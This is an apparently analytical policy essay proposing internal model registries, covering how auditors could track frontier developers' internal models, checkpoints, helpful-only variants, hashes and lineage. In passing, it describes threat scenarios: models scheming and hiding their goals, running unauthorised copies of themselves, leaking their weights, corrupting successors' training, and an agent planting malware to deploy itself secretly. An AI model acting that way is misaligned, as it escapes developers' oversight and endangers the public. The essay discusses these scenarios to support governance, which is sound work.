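# Internal model registries as a basis for auditing how frontier AI developers use their own models

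## Internal deployment and what an auditor needs to confirm

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They use new models internally before releasing them to customers, and some models are never released. An internal model registry is a developer's list of the models it runs internally, recording what each one is, who can access it and what it does. If the law required such a registry, an outside auditor could use it to check how a company uses its own models. So far the registry is a proposal. Developers publish scattered pieces of this information, and laws in California and New York require them to provide summaries of risk, but no developer has announced that it keeps a full registry open to outside testing.

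The name "model registry" is a little unfortunate, because engineers already use it for a kind of software catalogue. The open-source package MLflow includes one, in which a team saves a trained model under a name and version number so that colleagues can find it, compare it with others or go back to an older version. The catalogue holds only what engineers choose to save there, so a researcher who copies a model file to a cluster and runs it directly may leave no entry, and nobody outside the company relies on there being one. A government register is a list that a public authority holds and fills from what companies file. New York's frontier AI law provides for registration, but Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that it identifies developers and not their internal systems.

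### From training run to release

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Anyone with access to a checkpoint and enough hardware can run it as a working model.

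A variant is a version derived from a checkpoint, for instance by further training on a narrow task (fine-tuning), by removing safeguards or by compressing the weights so that the model needs less computing power to run. The variant that matters most for oversight is the helpful-only model, which complies with requests and lacks the refusals built into the released version. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with such models as ordinary industry practice and notes that companies keep them from the public to prevent misuse. Testers want them because refusals hide what a model can do. For example, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of its model Claude Mythos Preview in a virology trial, which compared people who had that model's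 help with people who had an older model or no model at all. Anthropic also ran a helpful-only variant through a test of automated influence campaigns, according to the system card for the later Mythos 5.1. A system card is the document in which a developer publishes its test results for a model.

Letting staff use a model for real work is a separate decision from releasing it. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour before opening an early version to widespread internal use. It had not held such a review before, and wanted assurance that the model wouldn't damage internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes a similar check for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, in which an evaluation can block internal use. A model cleared for internal use may get permissions that no customer's copy has. Kwon and Casper list reading the company's private code, writing experimental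 code and launching training runs.

A developer can release a checkpoint to the public in one product and restrict it in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two products with the same weights. Fable 5 went on general release with added safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it.

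### Which models count

Researchers disagree about what "internal deployment" covers. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words but add that the system must be in operation, not merely under development. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the exclusivity condition. They count any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the company, meaning work that materially shapes its AI research, development or operational infrastructure: AI research itself, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems. Delaney and colleagues' definition of "internal use" falls between these, covering unreleased models as well as released models that run internally with enhanced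 capabilities, expanded access or reduced safety filters.

Claude Mythos 5 shows how the choice of test affects what a registry covers. Partners outside Anthropic can use the model, so it fails the exclusivity test. Yet Anthropic's system card gives examples of staff using it for clearly privileged tasks, including an investigation into steering a model's behaviour and the translation of prompts for safety evaluations. A registry based on exclusivity would drop the model on the day the partners got access, even if Anthropic's staff kept using it for the same work.

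The opposite omission is easier to miss. The privileged-task definition leaves out a model that a company keeps entirely to itself and uses only to rank posts in a social feed. Kwon and Casper worry about roughly this case, in which a capable system with full access to behavioural data tunes an engagement algorithm. The table adds a fourth case, a model that staff use in exactly the form customers get.

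| Case | Exclusive to the company (Stix and colleagues; Kwon and Casper) | Performs privileged tasks (Charnock and colleagues) | Unreleased, or less restricted inside (Delaney and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview in internal use, before its announcement | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the hands of Anthropic's researchers | Left out | Counts | Counts |
| A public model, identical to the customers' version, writing training code | Left out | Counts | Left out, unless it has wider access |
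| An unreleased model that only ranks posts | Counts | Left out | Counts |

Charnock and colleagues address the case in the last row by arguing that a model available only to its developer is very likely to do privileged work eventually, and would then meet their definition. That seems right for a company's best general-purpose model, but is less convincing for specialised ones such as TestGen-LLM, a code-writing tool that, according to Stix and colleagues, Meta used only in-house for Instagram and Facebook.

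Much of the dispute over the definition comes from concern about different dangers. An unreleased model escapes the scrutiny of outside users, and its capabilities are hard for anyone outside the company to judge. A model that can change the training pipeline can do damage whether or not it has been released. There is good reason for a registry to use the widest definition, under which internal deployment is running a model for real work inside the company that developed it, whether or not the model is also released. Under either narrower definition, the developer has to judge whether the model is exclusively internal, or what kind of task it does, before writing an entry, and the auditor never sees the models excluded at that stage. The registry can instead record release status and type of task as fields in each entry. This makes the list longer and adds many unimportant models. Stix and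 colleagues limit their own analysis to highly advanced systems for a similar reason, but they allow a few exceptions among small models, such as the monitors that watch larger models for misbehaviour.

### How long models stay inside

OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for about six months before release, which is the best-known interval of this kind. Stix and colleagues also cite Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made public in early 2024. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the internal period has since shortened, citing three weeks of testing for GPT-5. They concede in a footnote that this figure is weak evidence, because it is how long METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access before the launch, and OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer.

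Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to internal use on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. Even then, only a small group of partners received access, for defensive cybersecurity work, and the model remained unavailable to the public.

OpenAI's record for 2026 is patchier. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, described a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced a mathematical result from this model about two months earlier. It gave staff limited access, paused that access after unwanted behaviour, and then restored it, all without releasing the model. GPT-6 Astra followed a quicker path, or at least a more visible one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported internal evaluations of Astra in August, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) still described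 the model as forthcoming on 1 September. Two days later, a limited set of organisations was first in line for access, as Axios reported in *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). None of these accounts gives the date when OpenAI's staff began working with Astra. But Liberty's *Living One Model Ahead* (2026) quotes the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, who called Astra probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and said that it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months.

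That remark fits an argument by Stix and colleagues (2025) that developers may come to hold back their best models, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers is very valuable to its owner and releasing it gives competitors the same help. It is hard for outsiders to establish whether the capability gap between internal and public models is widening. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that control is falling behind capability. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, citing that report, says the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones. These claims rest on testimony, without published measurements.

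Registry dates could soon matter legally. According to Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a law requiring developers to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require that the public have access to the model during the wait. To enforce either rule, a regulator would need to know when the model was ready and what the developer then used it for. At present, the regulator would have to ask the developer for this information.

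### Four questions for the auditor

After a model is released, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces no such signals, and that regulators therefore cannot reliably determine which internal systems exist on their own. Charnock and colleagues accept that an outsider would struggle to verify a developer's report, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record can be held against them later. That risk deters developers only if someone eventually discovers that a report was misleading. To rely on a registry, an auditor has to answer four questions.

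1. Does each listed model exist as described?
2. Is any model missing?
3. Is the model shown to the auditor the one in use?
4. Are its access and uses recorded truly?

A registry entry can describe a real model falsely. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so comparing their weight files would not tell an auditor which safeguards apply to the copy that staff use. A helpful-only variant has different weights from the released model, but a careless or evasive entry could list both under one product name. Each entry therefore has to describe the weights and the safeguards, and the auditor has to check both.

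Missing models are harder to catch, because checking the listed entries won't reveal them. Omissions can be innocent, since internal systems change continuously and without the version numbers that customers demand. Charnock and colleagues expect "constructing and reconciling an inventory" to be one of the main initial costs of reporting, which suggests they don't assume that developers already have a complete one. A case from early 2026 shows how hard it is for outsiders to explain an apparent omission. Anthropic says its published risk reports cover all its models at the time of publication. The most capable model in the February 2026 report was Claude Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview, which Anthropic calls significantly more capable, entered internal use on 24 February. Perhaps the report was complete when Anthropic finished it, or perhaps the company judged that the new model fell outside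 its scope. A registry with dated entries would at least let an auditor establish the order of events.

An auditor may test one model while the company runs another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their "most capable internal model(s) at the time of assessment". The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March, and Mythos Preview came into internal use on its ninth day, so for Anthropic that phrase could refer to different models at the start and at the end. A mismatch can therefore occur without bad faith. Model names are also a poor guide, since one name can cover several versions. On 28 August, days before Astra's release, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused while it tightened security for future versions of Astra. An auditor needs a way to check that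 the file being tested matches the file on the company's servers.

Access and use are the least stable parts of any entry. Staff gained, lost and regained access to OpenAI's long-running model within months, and a yearly inspection could easily have caught only one of those states. AI systems can have access too. Kwon and Casper describe arrangements in which one AI system decides which others to call on, and in which employees can rewrite a model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. An entry that read "coding assistance, 200 engineers" might be accurate when written and wrong a week later. The auditor would have to check the entry against records of what the model did, which the developer also keeps.

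## Registry and internal-oversight proposals from 2023 to 2025

Two groups of researchers, with different aims, developed the ideas behind an internal registry. From 2023, legal scholars and policy researchers argued that governments should keep a register of large AI models, as they do for drugs and chemicals. They designed such a register but tied it to public release. From early 2025, safety researchers argued that outsiders needed to know what companies were doing with their models before release. They asked for tests, policies and disclosures inside companies, but did not propose a register.

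### A national register

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, wrote that policymakers knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. They wanted each country to register models above a threshold of size and capability, at or slightly above GPT-4's level. A developer would file a confidential description of the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights or the data. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register. Hadfield and her colleagues thought existing law might be enough to begin.

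Governments would enforce the scheme by making it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. A developer that filed a deceptive description would face substantial penalties, and at the very least would lose its registration and therefore its lawful customers. The scheme needs few inspectors because customers have their own reasons to ask for proof of registration, but it is much less effective against a company that is not selling the model.

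The proposal doesn't specify when a developer must register a model. Its ban covers developers as well as buyers, so read literally, it would also stop a company from using its own unregistered model. But users, customers and service providers are the ones expected to ask for evidence of registration, and none of them would be checking a model that runs only inside the company.

Hadfield and colleagues also expected registration to separate careful companies from evasive ones, since a developer that refused to register would draw closer scrutiny from law enforcement. That reasoning makes sense for a product sold without registration. But if a company leaves an internal model off its filing, nobody outside the company sees that it was omitted. Hadfield and colleagues partly concede this when they describe the benefit as visibility into "at least good faith" developments.

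### What developers would file

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned the idea into a detailed design. Hadfield was one of the authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. Their example thresholds would leave out every model deployed before January 2024 and catch the next generation. A model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

- training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic;
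- the training data came to at least 10^14 tokens, the fragments into which a model divides text;
- the model uses at least 10^12 parameters (weights) at a time while running;
- training used at least 10^23 operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject or makes dangerous work in one easier. The subjects include biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement.

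The developer would report its identity, whether the weights are open, and the model's size, training compute, training data and general architecture. It would describe its security measures, the model's functions, the results of its own tests and how it monitors the model after release. It would also report the total computing capacity of the clusters that train and run its models, but not their location, which saboteurs and spies could use. Officials would keep nearly all of this confidential, but the public could look up whether a given model was registered.

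A registry has to handle many versions of the same model. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and by 2024 at least fifty models could go under that name. McKernon and colleagues would therefore let developers register a family of models and fully describe only the most capable member on each measured dimension. A new version would need a complete filing if it exceeded the previous best by, say, 20% in size, compute or data, or on a test of some dangerous capability. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. All members of a family would have to share the same security requirements and open-source status, so that developers couldn't put every model they made into one entry.

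That saves the developer work but omits much of what an auditor of internal use would want to know. A helpful-only variant has about the same size and training compute as the released model, so the developer would normally file only its name, or nothing if the variant never left the company. The 20% rule may also allow drift. If each new version uses 15% more compute than the last, and the developer always compares it with the version just before, the compute doubles after five versions without a complete filing. Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year, which might catch the change, but only if they compared the newest model with the one they had originally described.

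The report relies first on users for enforcement. Businesses would be fined if they didn't check that any qualifying model they used was on the register, and developers could display a certificate to make checking easy. The report compares this to banks' duty to verify their customers' identities. Developers would face a daily fine or a percentage of annual turnover. A percentage would scale with the developer's size, whereas a fixed sum large enough to deter a leading AI company could ruin a small academic team. The report sets no rate, but cites European data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of global turnover, and the $2.3 billion that Pfizer paid in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, about 4.6% of its turnover.

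McKernon and colleagues want a government agency to run the register itself, with as little outsourcing as possible. They point out that reliance on private credit ratings contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis, and that US aviation regulators let Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft. Government control would prevent a developer from editing the register after filing or deciding who reads it. Conflicts of interest would remain, though, because the developer would still supply every fact on the register.

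### Why filing waits for release

McKernon and colleagues considered requiring registration earlier in development and decided against it. Early in training, a developer can't say how much compute fine-tuning will take or what the finished model will be able to do, so the filing would be less reliable. There would also be many more filings, since companies try out models they never release. McKernon and colleagues expected an early duty to frustrate developers with no plans to deploy publicly. They preferred to require registration before the public got access, when the number of people who could misuse the model was about to grow.

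Under the 2024 design, Anthropic would not have had to file anything for Claude Mythos Preview during its weeks of internal use. Checks by users would not have made up for the missing filing, since the developer was the only user. Anthropic might not have had to file after the announcement either, because it gave access to selected partners and not to the general public.

McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if its developer loses control of it in testing or someone steals its weights. They think governments should eventually get information during development. Their own comparisons support going further, since American regulators require new drugs to be registered before clinical trials and pesticides before manufacture, and review nuclear facilities from the design phase.

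President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For those with dual-use capabilities, meaning both military and civilian applications, it also required reports on current or planned training. A reporting trigger based on training would cover a large model whether or not its developer planned to release it, but would reveal little about how staff used the model after training.

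### Looking inside the company

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, criticised safety testing that treats the public launch as the moment when a model must be proved safe. The criticism covered METR's own earlier work and the safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Testing before sale suits cars, which mainly endanger the people who will drive them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still in the laboratory. Thieves may steal its weights, employees may secretly misuse it, or it may act on goals that nobody intended. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this if staff have been using the model for weeks.

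At a minimum, METR wanted developers to forecast capabilities before training and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use. It also called for stronger security and internal monitoring. It asked companies to publish their policies for deciding when to scale up, disclosing dangerous capabilities and reducing risks, including risks from unreleased models. Independent experts would scrutinise the measures, and stronger whistleblower protection would give the public some assurance that companies followed their own policies. METR did not ask for a list of models. It also warned that openness can weaken security because keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft, which is a fair reason to keep a registry confidential but not to do without one.

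According to a footnote in the essay, when a company stops using a model or takes it off sale, the risks from that use stop, but if the company keeps the weights, they can still be stolen. A registry that lists only running models would omit a dangerous checkpoint stored unused on a disk, so an auditor worried about theft would also need a record of stored weights.

Later in 2025, Acharya and Delaney treated unreleased models as a national security issue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They feared theft, misuse and sabotage by foreign states. They also thought future models might learn to do harm on their own, for example by running unauthorised copies of themselves on company servers, leaking their own weights or code, or corrupting the training of their successors. They recommended that the US government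 expand its evaluations of internal systems and share intelligence with the companies that build them.

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an article in AI Frontiers, proposes that the government require companies to provide information about their most capable internal systems, their internal deployment practices and their security plans. It also suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements, could start testing them earlier in development. One example in the article is "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data and kept for its own engineers. A registry that required entries only for publicly released models would include the Gemini models Google sells but not this one.

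In July 2025, according to the same article, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal language models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Outsiders could not tell whether these were most of the company's internal models or a small part of them. Rules confined to the "most capable" systems would probably have covered only a few of the 52, and xAI would have chosen which.

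### The five recommendations of Stix and colleagues

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed a plan for governing internal deployment as a whole. They were particularly concerned that a company might use a misaligned model for AI research and lose control of it, or that a company might build up enormous power without anyone noticing. Their five recommendations, each of which would leave a company with different records, cover detecting and controlling scheming, internal usage policies, oversight bodies, targeted transparency and disaster resilience.

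Scheming means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides the fact. To detect it, a company has to keep the results of its tests and the alerts from its monitoring. To control it, the company also has to record which restrictions apply to the model, so that staff can tell when someone has lifted one. An auditor could use these records only if the company recorded the exact variant tested for each result.

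Usage policies are closer to a registry. They specify who may use an internal model and for what purposes, and they must cover other AI systems as well as staff. An auditor could therefore read the company's written permissions, but would still need records of what the model did, because permissions describe only intended use.

Before approving a model, members of an oversight body would need to know at least which model staff want to deploy, how it did in testing, what it is for and what safeguards it has. Their decisions would add dates and conditions to this information. An auditor could then look for models that were used before approval or beyond the conditions of their approval. This approach is limited because an oversight body learns about a model only when someone brings it forward.

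Under targeted transparency, a company would share selected information about internal deployment with selected outsiders, such as a government agency. This information could include facts from test results, usage policies and oversight decisions. Because the company would not have to publish everything, the arrangement protects trade secrets and security details. Its value depends on who chooses what is shared and with whom. Charnock and colleagues later drew up a much more detailed table of what to disclose.

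Disaster resilience means planning with public authorities for an internal deployment that goes badly wrong. The authorities would need to know whom to call, what the company would do and what help it would want. The plan would depend heavily on an accurate inventory, because nobody can shut down every copy of a model without knowing how many are running and on which machines.

None of these records would cover a deployment that nobody approved. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which cites Stix and colleagues on the loss of human oversight, describes how an AI agent could plant malware in the developer's infrastructure and set up an unauthorised deployment on the developer's servers. A rogue employee could do the same. A registry compiled from approvals would also omit such a deployment, so the company would have to compare the registry with what its computers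 were running.

### Who asks for an inventory

| Proposal | Trigger | Contents | Keeper | Reader | Means of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues | A model above a threshold of size and capability | Size, training methods, training data, known capabilities | Government | Officials, in confidence | Penalties for deception; customers ask for proof of registration |
| McKernon and colleagues | Public deployment of a model above a threshold | Developer, size, compute, data, architecture, security, test results, functions, monitoring | Government | Approved officials; the public can check whether a model is registered | Fines; users must check registration |
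| METR | Development and internal use | Policies on scaling up, dangerous capabilities and risk reduction | The company | The public and independent experts | Expert scrutiny; whistleblowers |
| Acharya and Delaney | Being one of the company's most capable internal systems | Information on those systems, deployment practices, security plans | The company | US government | Government evaluations earlier in development |
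| Stix and colleagues | Internal deployment | Scheming tests and controls, usage policies, oversight decisions, selected disclosures, emergency plans | The company | Oversight bodies and selected outsiders | Review by the oversight bodies |

Only Hadfield and colleagues and McKernon and colleagues ask for an inventory. Both propose a government list of large models, which the 2024 version limits to publicly deployed ones. The proposals from METR, Acharya and Delaney, and Stix and colleagues presuppose an inventory, because a company can't test every dangerous model before staff use it, or identify its most capable internal system, unless someone there knows what models it has. Later work by Delaney and colleagues makes the same assumption, since it allows risk reports to concentrate on the most capable or riskiest internal model.

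The methods in the last column of the table are weak. Fines punish a false filing only after someone has discovered it, and a customer who checks the register learns only that an entry exists. McKernon and colleagues include a stronger method among their precedents. The Federal Select Agent Program requires American laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to declare which ones they hold and who has access to them, and inspectors then check these declarations. The duty covers possession and use, whether or not the laboratory sells anything. McKernon and colleagues suggest that governments might keep similar access records for AI models that pose a serious chemical, biological or nuclear risk, but they leave such records out of the standard filing. An internal registry would apply the idea much more widely.

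### Burden and premature regulation

McKernon and colleagues warn that too much reporting could slow development, overload the agency and even discourage companies from complying. They propose collecting only what the register needs, mostly information that developers already have, and updating it twice a year. They rejected a quarterly schedule like the one that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024. But they keep the burden low partly by exempting internal models and most variants, and an internal registry can't make those exemptions.

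In their AI Frontiers article, Acharya and Delaney reply that disclosure about internal models need not be a great imposition, noting that at least one leading company has called for making it mandatory. That call suggests the company is willing to disclose, but it doesn't show how burdensome disclosure would be. A company may be happy to describe its best model but much less happy to account for every experimental copy. Acharya and Delaney add that oversight should be minimal for basic models and grow with capability, which would spare small developers most of the work.

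Some critics also think it is too early to regulate, because tests for dangerous capabilities are immature and rules based on them could turn out to be wrong. McKernon and colleagues agree about the tests, so they would attach no licence or safety standard to registration. They say that the register is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. A sceptical developer might not be reassured, since they suggest in the same report that a register could later support licensing, mandatory off switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development. Still, they argue reasonably that officials need some basic information before they can tell whether such measures are necessary.

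Acharya and Delaney argue that waiting could lead to worse regulation. They cite nuclear power, where the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl produced a public backlash and rules so strict that construction of new American plants stalled until 2013. They argue that a serious AI accident could bring a similar backlash and similarly strict rules for AI companies. The history only partly supports this argument, because the United States already licensed and inspected reactors before Three Mile Island, and this prevented neither the accident nor the backlash.

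The objection about burden is easier to answer if keeping a list of models is treated separately from filing it with the government. A company could record every model internally, send the government full descriptions of only the most dangerous ones, and let an auditor examine the rest on the company's premises. That would limit how much sensitive information leaves the company. The company would still have to keep the records, and the amount of work would depend on whether, for example, the fifty versions of GPT-3 needed one entry or fifty.

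## Identifying models, checkpoints and variants in a registry

The designers of a registry first have to decide whether to give an entry to each family of related models, each checkpoint, or each file that the company's servers load to answer requests. A public release largely settles the question, but inside the company, as Kwon and Casper note, engineers keep splitting off new versions, so it is rarely obvious where one model ends and the next begins.

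### One training run under three rules

In an invented example, a training run saves 500 checkpoints. Engineers pick 12 and train each one further in three branches, such as coding, mathematics and general assistance, which gives 36 models. Staff use four of the 36. Each of the four has a standard form and a helpful-only form, and engineers compress each form in two ways, one for speed and one for quality, so the servers load 16 files (4 × 2 × 2).

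If the registry lists families, the developer writes one entry for the whole family. McKernon and colleagues took this idea from American drug regulation, which lets a manufacturer register a medicine once for several dose strengths but requires a separate registration for a different route of administration. The comparison fits the two compressed builds, which are rather like two strengths of one drug, but it fits the helpful-only form poorly because that form behaves differently on the requests that worry an auditor. Families can also be very broad. The GPT-3 family ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, a 1,400-fold difference.

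If the registry lists checkpoints, the developer writes 540 entries: the 500 original checkpoints, the 36 branch models and the four helpful-only forms. This count assumes that each branch keeps only its final copy, and a real branch would save more. The training software can write an entry whenever it saves a file, so the listing takes less work than the number suggests. Most of the 540 will never be used for any work, and the list omits the 16 compressed files that staff use, because compressing a model is not training and produces no checkpoint. Adding those files brings the total to 556.

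A registry of served files would have 16 entries and would come closest to showing what the company runs. It would omit everything in storage, including 32 finished models that an employee could start up in an afternoon and a thief could steal. It would also omit the earlier models from which the 16 were derived, so an auditor who found a problem in one file couldn't tell which others had inherited it.

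| Unit of registration | Entries in the example | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | 1 | Disputes over where a family ends | Differences between members, including helpful-only forms |
| Saved checkpoint | 540 | Hundreds of unused copies to sort through | The 16 compressed files in use |
| Served file | 16 | Tracking every server that loads a model | Stored models and the ancestors of served ones |

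A mixture is probably better. The developer would write a full entry for each of the 16 served files and a shorter one for each ancestor. The ancestors are the eight uncompressed forms and the two to four checkpoints from which the four models branched. There must be at least two such checkpoints because each has at most three branches. An auditor would then read 26 to 28 entries. Software could record each of the other 528 to 530 files in one line, with a hash, a date and a storage location. The family name would still be a useful search field, but the developer could not use it to merge entries.

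### What a hash proves

An entry starts with a hash of the model's weights, because a developer could quietly move a name from one file to another. A hash is a short code computed from every byte of a file, and it is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256 method. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an auditor who gets the same hash from two files can treat them as identical. The weights can't be recovered from the hash, so a developer can share it without exposing the model.

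A large model is stored in many files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends a manifest that lists each file with its hash. Software can compute the hashes in parallel and can split the largest files into portions. It can then hash the manifest to get a single root hash, which test reports and other documents can cite as the model's identity.

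The manifest has to include more than the main weight files. Engineers often store a fine-tune as an adapter, a small extra file that the server loads on top of the original weights. The adapter changes the model's behaviour but leaves the hashes of the original files unchanged. In the example, a developer could make all four helpful-only forms this way, and a registry that hashed only the main files would list four models when staff had eight.

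Computing a hash doesn't involve running the model, so the hash doesn't show what the model can do or will refuse. If an engineer changes the last digit of one weight, the hash changes completely, though the model almost certainly behaves as before. Removing the model's refusals also produces an unrelated hash, so an auditor who has only the hashes can't tell the trivial change from the dangerous one. Models with the same hash can also behave differently. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, have the same weights but different safeguards.

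Compressing a model produces a file whose hash no longer matches the original's. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, which changes almost the whole file. *Signing ML Artifacts* therefore calls for a new signature after quantization, as it does after fine-tuning or distillation (training a new model to imitate an older one). *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is named for the gap between the model a developer signs and the quantized build that runs. In the example, none of the 16 served files has the same hash as any of the eight forms they came from. An auditor could ask the developer to repeat a conversion and compare the results, but this works only if the registry entry records the conversion program, its version and its settings, and the program produces identical bytes every time.

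### What a signature adds

A hash alone doesn't show who vouches for it. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, describes the standard signing procedure. The signer's software computes the hash and signs it with a private key. The recipient recomputes the hash from the file and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered the file since it was signed, the check fails.

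CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim ties a model to a hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim states something about the model, such as a test score. All have the form "as attested by identity A", and readers must decide whether to trust A. If A turns out to have lied, they can trust A less in future.

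This works reasonably well between a company and its customers, but less well for an internal registry. CoSAI argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement have to compromise several parties, such as the system that produces the model and the one that manages the signing keys. A developer auditing itself runs both, so a signature would protect the registry against an intruder, or an employee without the keys, but not against a decision by the company to sign something false. The signature would still make it harder for the company to deny that decision later.

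CoSAI also advises signing a model as early as possible, because a malicious insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It recommends checking the signature again just before the weights are loaded into memory. A model that never leaves the company may never be published, so the important signature is the one made at the end of training.

### Dates, ancestors and compute

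The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of experts from member countries' security agencies, has published voluntary guidelines for an AI "bill of materials", a structured list of a system's components. The guidelines define a model's timestamp as the date of its latest update but allow the official release date instead, so an entry for a model that staff had used for six weeks before its announcement might show only the announcement date. A registry needs separate dates for the end of training, first internal use, any suspension and retirement. It also needs to record when each entry was written, so that an auditor can see if it was weeks late.

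Recording lineage is harder. Each entry should give the hashes of the model's parents and the step that produced it from them, such as fine-tuning or compression. The developer can then find every model descended from a faulty checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether an internal model is a fine-tuned or distilled relative of a public one, because this helps outsiders infer what safety training the internal model probably had. Since disclosure could alert competitors to a new training run, they suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay.

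A model can influence a later model without passing on its weights, either by serving as its teacher in distillation or by writing some of its training data. Both kinds of influence belong in the later model's lineage, but the developer's word may be the only evidence for them. It is also hard to prove which data a model was trained on. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods cannot efficiently create a cryptographic link between records of training data and the models derived from that data.

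Where a child model does inherit its parent's weights, an auditor with access to both models can test the claimed lineage. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reviews ways to do this. Simple measures of the distance between two sets of weights can detect a descendant that has stayed close to its parent. Watermarks are less dependable because the developer has to insert them in advance, and an earlier survey found none that reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning. The paper's own method looks for a pattern that training leaves in the weights. Independently trained models share some of this pattern, so the method has to isolate the part specific to a checkpoint before it can compute a lineage score. The score is statistical evidence, which is weaker than the practical certainty a matching hash provides.

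The paper also mentions proof-of-learning, in which a developer produces a transcript of the training to show how it arrived at a model. The method doesn't work for checkpoints already in circulation, because nobody kept the transcripts. A registry could require developers to keep them from the start. The hundreds of unused checkpoints in the example would then be useful, because an auditor could pick two neighbouring ones and ask for a rerun of the training between them.

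McKernon and colleagues want training compute reported as a total that includes fine-tuning and other later work, accurate to within 10%. When several models branch from one training run, adding up their totals counts the shared run repeatedly. Suppose the main run in the example took 10^26 operations, each branch added 2 × 10^24, and all 12 checkpoints came from near the end of the run. Each branch model would then have a total of about 1.02 × 10^26. The 36 totals would add up to about 3.7 × 10^27 operations, some 21 times the 1.7 × 10^26 that the chips performed. Each entry should therefore give the compute for its own step as well as the running total. The 10% margin also matters more here than it would for a single product, because 10% of the main run is 10^25 operations, enough for five undeclared branches.

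### Evaluations and retirement

An evaluation result applies directly only to the file that was tested. If the developer in the example tested only the four standard models before compression, it would have no direct result for any of the 16 files in use. Testing all 16 might be a waste of effort, since compression often changes a model's performance only slightly. But the entry should record whether a result comes from the listed file or its parent, along with the date, the tester and the hash. Otherwise, a standard model's good result on a refusal test could be listed under the helpful-only version, to which it doesn't apply.

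McKernon and colleagues include a status field in their government register, with values such as "on the market" and "recalled". Internal models need other values: in training, in storage, in use, suspended, retired and deleted. Retired and deleted have to be separate because a retired model can still be stolen. Companies have a practical reason to delete many checkpoints, since a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, and 500 such checkpoints fill a petabyte. The registry should keep a model's entry after the file is deleted, or the lineage of every descendant will be incomplete. If a parent model has been deleted, though, the auditor has a hash but no model to test, so there is a case for making developers keep the ancestors of any model still in use.

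### Prompts, tools and surrounding software

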